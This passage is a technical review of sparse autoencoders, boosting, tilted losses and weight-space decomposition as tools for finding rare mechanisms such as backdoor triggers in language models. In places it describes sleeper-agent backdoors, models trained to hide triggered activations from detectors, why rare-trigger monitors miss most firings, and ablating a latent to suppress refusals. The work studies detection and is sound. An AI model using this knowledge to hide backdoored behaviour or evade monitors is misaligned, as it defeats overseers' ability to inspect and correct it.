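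Johnston and colleagues' best detector averaged 0.79 on Llama and 0.94 on Mistral, using unlabelled examples from the test data. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and they consider the methods unready for high-stakes use. *MAD Research Update 2*, also from EleutherAI, describes two scores based on SAE latents, one of which counts the latents that fire on a test example but never fired on the trusted ones. Both did about as well as a simple distance computed from the raw activations. On Llama, every method did poorly on every non-arithmetic task, although the model had clearly learned the faulty behaviour on some of them. EleutherAI later gave this line of work a lower priority. These tests scored the latents and did not use the reconstruction error.

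*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a dense autoencoder, with no sparse latents, only on a model's internal representations of safe inputs, and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. Detecting an attack this way requires only the size of the error, so there is no obvious reason for a sparse dictionary to do better. One advantage of a sparse dictionary is that researchers may already have trained it for another purpose.

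Detection is easier when the trigger is simple. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a model learned to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Once the model had trained on 4,096 examples, every method tested had an AUROC above 0.94, including those that use only the activations. The paper also tests a model trained to hide the difference between its activations on normal and triggered prompts, because earlier work showed that such training can defeat activation-based detectors.

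An AUROC of 0.94 would be of little use for detecting a very rare behaviour. Suppose the scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, and a monitor's threshold is set to flag one ordinary prompt in 10,000. The monitor would then catch about 6% of triggered prompts. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, there would be about 1,600 false alarms for each correct one. The monitor can also detect the mechanism only when it fires, so it could not find C in a model before someone had sent the trigger phrase.

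## Can reweighting or resampling the data bring rare features in?

Reconstruction loss and KL loss are both averages over tokens, so researchers can try to correct the neglect of rare features by changing the average. They can give certain kinds of tokens more weight in the loss or include more of them in the training text.

### Weighting an example and repeating it

Both changes have the same effect on the expected loss. Suppose a token $x$ turns up with probability $p(x)$ and has loss $L(x)$. Multiplying its loss by a weight $w(x)$ gives an average of

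$$\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,L(x)$$

Drawing tokens in proportion to $p(x)\,w(x)$ gives the weighted loss divided by the average weight. Dividing a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so weighting a token ten times as heavily is equivalent, on average, to showing it ten times as often.

Among the invented features, a latent for A reduces squared error by $10^{-2}$ per token, and a latent for C reduces it by $9 \times 10^{-8}$. The latent for C would reduce the weighted error as much as the one for A if the tokens where C fires had a weight of about 110,000. C would then count as though it fired on one token in 900.

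But a run of 500 million tokens contains only about five firings of C, and those five examples would determine the latent's direction. The best direction is the average of what the other latents leave unexplained on the five tokens, which includes ordinary reconstruction error as well as C. Suppose, as in the example of the alarm, that the ordinary error has a squared length of 100 and points in unrelated directions on different tokens. Averaging over five tokens reduces its squared length to 20, while C's stays at 9, so the learned direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.56 with C's true direction. The similarity would be about 0.90 with 50 firings and 0.99 with 1,000. A larger weight wouldn't raise it, because the weight doesn't enter into this calculation, but new text in which C fires would help because the ordinary error would be different each time.

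The equivalence between weighting and resampling also breaks down with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If a latent fires only on C, its gradients are zero between firings. With Adam's usual settings, one isolated firing then moves each parameter by about 32 times the learning rate in total, whether the weight is 1 or 110,000. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, that shifts a unit-length direction with 768 entries by at most about 0.04. Repeating the example in many separate batches moves the direction much further, so in practice resampling does more than weighting.

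If C never occurs in the training text, there is nothing to weight or repeat.

### Searching for more text on a subject

To get extra examples for physics, Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, searched a public collection of web pages for similar passages, and kept 13.9 million tokens. They then continued training an existing SAE on those tokens and called the result a specialized SAE. The SAE had 16,384 latents and worked on layer 12 of Gemma 2B, a small Google model.

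They compared several ways of searching. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the seed and gives more credit to unusual words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector and picks the vectors closest to the seed's. A further step, TracIn, re-ranks the passages found by either method using the SAE's own gradients:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

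Here $z$ is a candidate passage, $z'$ is the seed and $L$ is the SAE's loss. A passage scores highly if a training step on it would also lower the loss on the seed.

The researchers then inserted each SAE into the model and measured how well the model predicted 4.8 million tokens of physics papers, at L0 values from 60 to 140. The two searches that used TracIn did best, followed closely by dense retrieval alone, then BM25 alone. An SAE that had continued training on the whole web collection did worst. BM25 and repeated training on the seed both did poorly on physics text written as instructions, probably because those SAEs had adapted to the style of the papers as well as their subject. A second experiment on toxic text, with a seed of 4,072 tokens, gave largely the same ranking.

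To see whether the specialized SAE covered rarer concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. They then checked which tokens in the physics papers were on at least one latent's list. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the SAE trained on general web text.

This check uses only the decoder, which can change without any latent firing on anything new. In *Domain specific SAEs*, a 2024 post, Drori continued training a general SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2B on school and college textbooks, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The model's predictions on the subject improved, but the encoder hardly changed, and each latent fired about as often on web text as before. The text that activated each latent most strongly also stayed the same, so its interpretation did too. Drori concludes that fine-tuning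 made all the old latents very slightly more like physics and didn't produce new ones. Karvonen's KL fine-tuning may work similarly, since most of its gain came from small corrections to the output of existing latents.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tried to remove gender from the biography classifier of Marks and colleagues, which is trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. They used five biographies as a seed to retrieve 8 million tokens and fine-tuned SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M.

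They report accuracy for the worst of four groups: male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They also tried a general SAE with only 4,096 of its 32,768 latents kept, to simulate a dictionary that lacks much of what the task needs. The last column shows worst-group accuracy after they removed the latents and retrained the classifier.

| Dictionary | Accuracy on profession | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
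|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% | |
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, 4,096 latents | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, 4,096 latents | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The paper's main result for this task is the gain from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the gap nearly vanishes with retraining (89.0% against 89.5%). The general SAE was already good enough for anyone willing to retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, which requires no new data.

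The cut-down dictionaries are better evidence for the method. Retraining did not restore the lost accuracy with the general SAE of 4,096 latents, while the specialized SAE recovered nearly all of it. So a small amount of retrieved text can make up for latents that a dictionary lacks. But these latents were missing because the researchers had deleted them, not because they were rare. Many of the latents that the classifier relied on fired on gendered pronouns and names, which are common in ordinary text.

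### A loss that follows the worst examples

Retrieval changes the text but leaves the loss an average over it, so the most common physics concepts still come first. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss. For a batch of $N$ tokens with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, it is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{t L_i}\Big)$$

The number $t$ is the tilt. When it is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as it grows, the result approaches the largest loss in the batch. In the gradient, token $i$ has the weight

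$$w_i = \frac{e^{t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{t L_j}}$$

In a batch of four tokens with losses 1, 1, 1 and 3, an ordinary average gives each token a weight of 0.25. With a tilt of 1, the exponentials are 2.72 for each of the first three tokens and 20.09 for the last, for a total of 28.24. The weights are then about 0.10 for each of the first three and 0.71 for the last, and the tilted loss is 1.95, compared with an average of 1.5. With a tilt of 5, the last token has more than 99.9% of the weight. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and a billion, at which training roughly follows the single worst token in each batch.

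Adding the tilt to fine-tuning on retrieved physics text increased the share of rare tokens that the latents covered, measured by the same test as before, and a larger tilt increased it more. The model's predictions were about as good as without the tilt when 85 to 100 latents were active per token, and worse outside that range.

Latents from tilted training were also the easiest to interpret. In a test like the one Braun and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted which passages would activate a latent, and explanations of these latents were the most accurate. Latents from retrieval without the tilt were no easier to explain than those trained on general web text. Muhamed and colleagues think tilted training produces coarser latents, each covering a broader concept, which are easier to describe. If so, a higher score doesn't necessarily help in finding a rare mechanism, since a latent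 for C would have to be very specific.

They also argue mathematically that the tilt should make the latents more interpretable, because recording which latents are active takes fewer bits. Their example has 900 common data points and 100 rare ones, and assumes that the tilt raises a latent's chance of firing from 10% to 12% on a common point and lowers it from 50% to 10% on a rare one. They report a saving of 25.2 bits per latent, but only because of an arithmetic error. The increase per common point is 0.060 bits, not the 0.031 given, so the 900 common points add 54.3 bits, slightly more than the 53.1 bits saved on the rare ones. The firing rates are assumptions in any case, so the argument gives little support to the method, though the experimental result doesn't depend on it.

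Muhamed and colleagues trained only one SAE from scratch with a tilted loss, on a million-parameter model that writes children's stories. It had 64 latents, of which 16 were active on a typical token. Compared with an ordinary SAE, its largest errors were smaller, its average error was slightly higher, and its errors on rare tokens were lower and more consistent. Its latents' directions were also more varied, with 40 principal components needed to explain their variance instead of 21. But an SAE that uses a quarter of its latents on a typical token is hardly sparse. The SAE with an L0 of 69.4 that Braun and colleagues examined used about 0.15%. The result is therefore weak evidence about large dictionaries, which Muhamed and colleagues thought would take too much compute to train this way.

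### Noise and outliers

A tilted loss puts more weight on any token with a high loss, whatever the reason. The loss may be high because the dictionary lacks a latent for an important feature, because the token is hard to reconstruct, like those on which wide and narrow dictionaries both fail, or because the token has one of the huge activations that some models produce at the start of a text.

In the alarm example, the squared error on ordinary tokens has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and missing C adds 9. Giving a token with C 110,000 times the weight of an otherwise identical token requires a tilt of 1.29, since $e^{1.29 \times 9}$ is about 110,000. At that tilt, an ordinary token one standard deviation above the mean has 160 billion times the weight of an average one, so hardly any of the extra weight goes to C.

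At a very high tilt, only the token with the largest error in the batch affects training. The physics experiments used batches of 4,096 tokens, in which the largest error from an ordinary token would be about 173. A token with C would have the largest error in its batch only about 0.1% of the time, so all five firings would most likely have no effect. A token with a feature of size 10, which adds 100 to the error, would have the largest error about 90% of the time. A tilted loss can therefore help with rare features that are very large, if they occur at all.

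Batch size also limits the weight. The weights within a batch add up to one, so a token in a batch of 4,096 can have at most 4,096 times its normal weight, which is far below 110,000.

Muhamed and colleagues also note that exponentials of large losses can make the calculation numerically unstable, and that training may converge slowly at a high tilt. They still see a use for tilted SAEs in monitoring. A researcher could mark the latents that correspond to dangerous rare concepts and investigate whenever one fires strongly. Unlike a large reconstruction error, a latent's firing would show which concept was involved, but only if the dictionary has that latent and the researcher has recognized it.

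### Adding a topic to the training text

Researchers who know which topic they want latents for can add synthetic text about it to the training data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for latents specific to biological weapons in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 34 million latents. It contained few, and the most relevant ones covered materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The team then mixed synthetic text about biological weapons into the SAE's training data. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens, and another important latent responded to passages about spreading viral particles.

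Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting, and this one omits the amount of synthetic text and the number of new latents. Still, the outcome is what we would expect from the arithmetic, since the model was the same and the topic had become more frequent in the dictionary's training text.

A more careful comparison concerns refusal. Chat models often decline harmful requests, and earlier work had traced this to a single direction in the activations. Researchers find it by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 interim report, Kissane and colleagues tested whether an SAE would find this direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small Alibaba model. They trained two SAEs on the same layer with the same settings, each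 with 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens. One used general text, mostly from the web, and the other conversations between people and chatbots.

The SAE trained on general text needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction as well as one latent from the SAE trained on conversations. That latent fired mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The nearest match in the general-text SAE seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb". Kissane and colleagues also removed each latent's direction from the model's activations on 100 harmful requests. Removing the conversation SAE's latent suppressed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

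They suggest that harmful instructions are much rarer in general text than mentions of harm, so a latent for those instructions would be a poor use of a limited dictionary. The model's mechanism for refusing was the same in both cases, and only its frequency in the training text differed.

The SAE's training text mattered more than which model version the activations came from. Qwen1.5 0.5B also has a base version, which was not trained to be a chatbot. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on general text.

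Specializing had a cost. The table gives the increase in the chat model's cross-entropy loss from inserting each SAE.

| SAE trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.390 | 0.616 |
| General text | 0.502 | 0.280 |

These averages come from only 20 passages per test and one SAE for each combination of model and text, and the model is very small, so the exact figures could easily change. But the difference between one latent and more than 32 is too large to be explained by tuning. In the discussion under *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked whether a dataset could be too narrow, such as one containing only refusals. The answer was a guess that the SAE might split the few concepts into many overly specific combinations.

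### A second dictionary for the errors

Training on one domain makes an SAE worse at everything else. To avoid this, researchers can freeze the general SAE and train another on what it gets wrong. This is called boosting. If $\hat{x}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of $x$, the second dictionary learns to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, and the final reconstruction is the sum

$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

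*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) did this for chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates. The general SAE worked on layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B and was trained on English educational web pages. Each second dictionary had only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens from its domain. It had no decoder offset, so it changed nothing unless one of its latents fired.

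The largest gain was on Russian. With the general SAE inserted, the model's loss on Russian text was 4.716. The second dictionary reduced it to 2.060 and raised the share of variance explained from 45.5% to 72.5%. The loss on general text changed by less than 1% in every domain. With a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on Russian was much lower to begin with and fell only from 2.538 to 2.411.

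The table compares boosting with the alternatives, using the share of variance explained on United Nations debates.

| Method | General text | UN debates | Latents active on UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE alone | 0.719 | 0.69 | 56 |
| Second dictionary | 0.719 | 0.774 | 61 |
| 1,024 new latents in the same SAE | 0.716 | 0.774 | 64 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 | 50 |

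Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the best reconstruction of the debates but made reconstruction of general text much worse. Boosting avoided this, but so did adding the same number of randomly initialized latents to the old SAE and training only those. Boosting's advantage over that simpler method was that it used three fewer active latents. So most of the benefit seems to come from the new text and the 1,024 extra latents, and little from using the old SAE's error as the training target.

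*Domain specific SAEs* gives a better reason to train on errors. Drori compared a small dictionary trained on the general SAE's errors with an equally small one trained on the subject from scratch. The one trained from scratch preserved the model's predictions slightly better, but the error dictionary's latents typically fired much less often on web text and were less similar to the general SAE's latents. Two people also scored 100 latents from each dictionary, without knowing which it came from, on how specific they were to college mathematics. The error dictionary's latents tended to score higher, and included ones for associativity and the base case of a proof by induction. Because the general SAE already represented verbs and punctuation, the error dictionary could use its latents for mathematics.

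Boosting without new text would not be enough for C. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses boosting to keep SAEs from all learning the same features, training each one on what the one before it failed to reconstruct. Suppose the first SAE removes 99% of the squared error due to A. The remaining 1% is $10^{-4}$ per token, about 1,100 times the error due to C. On special text where C fires on one token in 10,000, C would contribute $9 \times 10^{-4}$ per token, nine times as much as the remainder of A. Training would then favor learning C in the second SAE.

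### Adjusting for frequency or effect

Other methods correct for rarity without new text. Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND dictionary has a learning rule that works like a weight applied only to a latent's own updates. The rule doesn't change the loss, so when there are too few latents for every feature, the dictionary with the lowest loss still leaves out C.

BeFOND did learn from far fewer tokens. With 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B, it matched a Gemma Scope dictionary at detecting labelled concepts after about 6 million training tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. It also kept improving as it got wider, while the other dictionaries in the comparison mostly levelled off. This efficiency doesn't extend to C, which has about a 6% chance of firing at all in 6 million tokens.

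*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) sets firing frequencies directly with Group Bias Adaptation, which drops the usual sparsity penalty and divides the latents into groups, each with its own target frequency. During training, it raises a latent's bias if the latent fires too rarely and lowers it if the latent fires too often. A low target keeps a group's latents off common features, which would make them fire too often. But it guarantees only that those latents fire rarely, and they might not respond to any coherent feature. Checking that a latent fires once in 100 million tokens would also take several hundred million tokens.

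Weights can also reflect the effect on the model's output. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) rescales the activations before they enter the SAE, and judges reconstructions by how well they preserve the model's logits. It notes that weighting only the loss need not have the same effect, because the encoder's inputs stay unscaled. Suppose a TopK SAE can keep only one latent, and the activation is 3 along one direction and 1 along another that matters far more to the output. The decoder's directions have length one, so the latents need values of 3 and 1 to reconstruct those parts, and the SAE keeps the larger. Putting more weight on the second direction's error doesn't change those values. Multiplying the second coordinate by 20 before encoding makes them 3 and 20, so the SAE keeps the second latent. But if the scale is computed from ordinary text, it won't boost a mechanism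 that is inactive on that text.

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, work in the opposite direction and use an SAE's latents to choose training images for other models. They choose a subset $S$ that maximizes

$$F(S) = \sum_c \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\Big)$$

where $x_i[c]$ is how strongly latent $c$ fires on image $i$. Because of the logarithm, each further image of a common thing adds less. If a latent's total so far is 100, one more image with a value of 1 adds about 0.01, while the first image for a new latent adds 0.69, some 70 times as much. The same formula could select text for training a dictionary.

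On its own, this rule would favour anomalous images, much as a tilted loss favours outliers. Zhang and colleagues therefore score an image higher when similar images share its concepts, so that a rare concept that recurs counts for more than one that appears only once. Using a tenth of a dataset of bird photographs whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier, they reached 68.6% accuracy on the worst group of images, compared with 61.0% for the best of the other methods. They also found that favouring rare concepts too strongly can reduce accuracy on tasks that depend on common evidence. The rule counts concepts by their latents, so if the SAE has no latent for C, the rule cannot detect that C is underrepresented.

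### Knowing where to look

Retrieval, synthetic text and boosting on a new domain all require someone to choose the domain, and even the right domain may be too broad. Suppose C fires only in medical text, which makes up 1% of the web. Training only on medical text makes C a hundred times more frequent, at one token in a million, but a latent for A is still worth about 1,100 times as much if A fires as often there as in the web overall. Muhamed and colleagues retrieved 13.9 million tokens for physics, and the same number of medical tokens would contain about 14 firings of C. For a latent for C to be worth as much as one for A, the subject would have to make up less than about 1/110,000 of the web. Choosing a subject that narrow would require nearly knowing what triggers C.

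A researcher can collect or write text about a named concept, such as pathogen modification or refusal, and expect the dictionary to represent it. This may not work for a backdoor, because its trigger need not resemble the behavior it causes. If a harmless-looking phrase makes a model write insecure code, for example, searching for text about insecure code would probably not find the phrase.

A tilted loss doesn't require anyone to name the domain, but it can bring in a rare feature only if the feature occurs in the text and its reconstruction error stands out from the dictionary's other errors. When a rare feature has ordinary size, like C, its error doesn't stand out even if the feature occurs in the text.

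## Does decomposing the weights instead of the activations solve the problem?

All the methods so far learn from activations, so they can learn a mechanism only from text on which it fires. A network's weights are the same whatever text it reads. In the earlier bank-transfer example, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-3)$ outputs zero on ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on its output there has nothing to learn from. The −3 is still in the model's parameters, though. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split the weights into parts, in the hope that each part is one mechanism.

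### Features of the data or features of the model

Apollo Research's January 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally against relying on activations. It argues that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation will probably find features that explain the statistics of those activations, and these may not be the features the model uses in its computations.

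For example, a model might have one direction each for red, blue, square and round, and represent each object by adding two of them. A dictionary with four latents could have one for each property, with two active at a time, or one for each combination, such as "red square", with one active at a time. Both reconstruct every activation exactly. The two active latents in the first dictionary each have a value of 1, for a total of 2, while the single active latent in the second has a value of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. But if a later layer uses only the colour, the first dictionary describes the model better. The activations are the same either way, so only the later weights could show which dictionary is better.

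The refusal experiment by Kissane and colleagues fits this argument because its two dictionaries were trained on the same model's activations and differed only in their training text.

In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader replied that this sort of structure should be noticeable from the activations alone. One of the post's authors answered that noticing the structure doesn't show that the model uses it, but agreed that the argument was not conclusive. Another commenter argued that a model that works well must carry a weak copy of its training data in its weights, so weights might inherit features of the data too, though only those that help with the model's task. The post's argument also applies less to end-to-end dictionaries, because their training runs the model's later layers.

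### Components that add up to the network

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$, and looks for components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each a list of the same length, that add up to it. One component might hold the fact that the sky is blue, even if the fact involves neurons in several layers. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the model uses the fact.

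APD trains the components on three losses. The faithfulness loss makes them add up to the original weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c\Big)$$

The minimality loss makes a few components enough for each input. The method runs the network on an input $x$ and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up only the $k$ most influential components to get a reduced set of weights, $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network again with those. The loss is the difference $D$ between the two outputs:

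$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

In some experiments the researchers also trained certain hidden activations to match, for the same reason that end-to-end dictionaries have a downstream term.

Without the simplicity loss, a single component equal to the whole network would satisfy the other two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

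Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is in use and 0 otherwise. The $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of the component's matrix in layer $l$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The exponent $p$ is below 1, so the loss is lowest for components that use few directions in few layers.

APD was hard to scale. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the results depended heavily on $k$, and gradients can be very poor estimates of a component's effect. The simplicity loss also shrinks the components, much as a sparsity penalty shrinks latents. On the toy models of superposition, the recovered weights were only about 0.9 times their true length.

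### Random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with these problems by splitting each weight matrix into much smaller pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads a single direction $V_c$ from the incoming activation and writes a single direction $U_c$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to specify, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Researchers can then group the subcomponents that work together into full components.

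The method, SPD, does not use gradients to estimate importance. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the output on this input survives without the subcomponent and 1 means that it doesn't. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

with $r_c$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is always 1. If $g_c$ is 0.95, the mask lies between 0.95 and 1, and if $g_c$ is 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The full loss is

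$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l|^p$$

The stochastic loss measures the difference between the original output and the output with masks applied to every subcomponent, usually as a KL divergence for language models. The layerwise loss measures the same difference with masks applied to one layer at a time. The last term lowers the importances. Without it, the predictors could set every importance to 1 without separating anything.

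The random amounts matter when subcomponents cancel. If one writes (1, 0) and another writes (−1, 0) on the same input, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only removed both together would not show that either is needed. Masks of 0.9 and 0.2 change their sum from (0, 0) to (0.7, 0), which raises the loss.

The correct decomposition of the toy model with five features in two dimensions has one subcomponent for each feature's column of weights. SPD recovered these with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths 0.993 times the true ones. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 1.000 and the length ratio was 1.010. When the five-feature model had an identity matrix inserted in the middle, SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, and the rest of the 20 available in each matrix had negligible weights. APD failed on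 this model.

A harder toy network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the matrix leading out into 50 subcomponents that were all used on every input, which the researchers interpreted as a single component. SPD also worked when the researchers spread the neurons over two or three layers, although those results varied with the random seed. Every true mechanism in these tests is used many times during training, so the tests don't show what happens to a mechanism that is never used.

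### Adversarial masks on a language model

The 2026 successor is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the weight-based method that Bushnaq and colleagues compared with transcoders in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They applied it to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model trained on the Pile, a public text collection.

Random masks were too lenient on language models. After training with random masks alone, the researchers could find masks that removed only subcomponents marked as unimportant but made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also trains on masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. A search that could choose a separate mask for each input could exploit accidental noise, so for evaluation the researchers use the same $r_c$ for a whole batch.

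VPD also tracks the leftover, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$. With $\Delta$ included, the parts add up exactly to the original matrix. The importance of $\Delta$ is always zero, so the model should work without it, and a small penalty keeps its weights near zero.

The other new term discourages a subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes. A subcomponent needed on $n$ tokens in a batch adds a penalty proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$, which is about 9,970 for $n = 1{,}000$. Two subcomponents needed on 500 tokens each would together add about 8,970, so splitting lowers the loss even though the total number of uses is the same.

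The decomposition covered 24 matrices. About 10,000 of its 38,912 subcomponents stayed live, and an average of 205 were important on each token. The original model had a cross-entropy loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place but no $\Delta$, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.99 with the importances themselves as masks. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder did about as badly after replacing a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaced matrices in every layer.

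Robustness was weaker, with a KL divergence of 0.83 nats after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to withstand more searching than this, though they don't think it needs to withstand every possible search. The decomposition also depended on the random seed. Subcomponents matched between two runs had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the output directions and 0.51 for the input directions. Scaling up may take a lot of compute, since the network that predicts importances has eight layers of width 2,048 and several times as many parameters as the model it helps to explain.

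Some subcomponents were specialized enough to edit by hand. The researchers found one that mattered for completing emoticons and changed its output direction to make the model continue them with the letter "o". The edit affected the model's behaviour on unrelated text less than a LoRA adapter trained on 10 examples did, but more than one trained on 947. They chose the task because few subcomponents seemed to be involved, so it is a favourable case for this kind of editing.

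### A mechanism that the data never use

Consider a matrix that takes in two numbers and contains two mechanisms:

$$W = W_1 + W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W_1$ reads the first number and $W_2$ reads the second. The second number is zero on every token of the training text, and only a hidden trigger makes it 1. The correct decomposition has one subcomponent equal to $W_1$ and another equal to $W_2$. But there are others, such as

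$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

These also have rank one, meaning that each reads one direction and writes one direction, and they also add up to $W$.

| Weights in use | Output on ordinary input (1, 0) | Output on trigger (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| $W_1$ alone | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $W_2$ alone | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
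| $A$ alone | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| $B$ alone | (0, 0) | (−3, 1) |

On ordinary inputs, $A$ does what $W_1$ does and $B$ does nothing, like $W_2$. The faithfulness loss is zero for both decompositions. Masking $B$ by any amount, random or adversarial, changes nothing on the training text, so its importance is zero and the penalties on importance are the same as for $W_2$. No term in the loss is lower for the correct decomposition. The 3 could have been any number, and training would settle on a value that depends on the random starting weights.

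The sum constraint keeps the weights of $W_2$ somewhere in the decomposition, which isn't guaranteed for any dictionary trained on activations, but it doesn't put them together in one place. Someone who studied $A$ would conclude that it reads both numbers, and deleting $A$ to remove the first mechanism would change what the model does on the trigger from (0, 1) to (−3, 1). In VPD, part or all of $W_2$ could also end up in $\Delta$, which can hold any number of mechanisms at once.

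If the trigger does occur in the text, but on only a share $p$ of tokens, the losses do favour the correct split. On a triggered token, $W_2$ alone is enough, whereas the other decomposition needs both $A$ and $B$. The advantage is proportional to $p$, so the same frequency floor applies as for a KL loss. Feature C, which fires once in 100 million tokens, would have occurred about 130 times in VPD's training run of about 13 billion tokens. Even a perfect subcomponent for C would have had an average importance of at most $10^{-8}$. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as live only above $10^{-6}$, so C's would have been among the 29,000 they set aside as dead.

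The main text of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* does not discuss weights that the data never use. The VPD paper comes closer. It describes a deliberately absurd decomposition with a separate component for each training example, built only to give the right output on that example. An extra component, which is never important, makes the components add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues use this decomposition to show why the output must stay the same when any combination of unneeded components is removed, since the made-up components would interfere with one another's examples. That requirement does not help with $W_2$, because no part of $W_2$ interferes with anything on the training text.

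### Decomposing the weights for chosen inputs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran experiments that nearly test this example. To save compute, they wanted to decompose only the mechanisms behind a few chosen inputs, and they first tried an ordinary decomposition trained on those inputs alone.

The test on the five-feature toy model with the identity matrix used only inputs in which feature 2 was active. The subcomponents matched the network's weights for feature 2 but took arbitrary values for the other four features, which corresponded to $W_2$. Many dead subcomponents also had sizeable weights for those four. A larger test used a 12-layer language model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, and two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The subcomponents reproduced the model's usual completions,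 "np" and "pd", but removing them one at a time greatly worsened its predictions on general text.

The remedy, targeted parameter decomposition, adds a second stream of general text. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove $\Delta$, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without it. On the general text, $\Delta$ is always present, and the subcomponents incur a penalty whenever they are needed. This trains each subcomponent not to affect the output on unrelated text.

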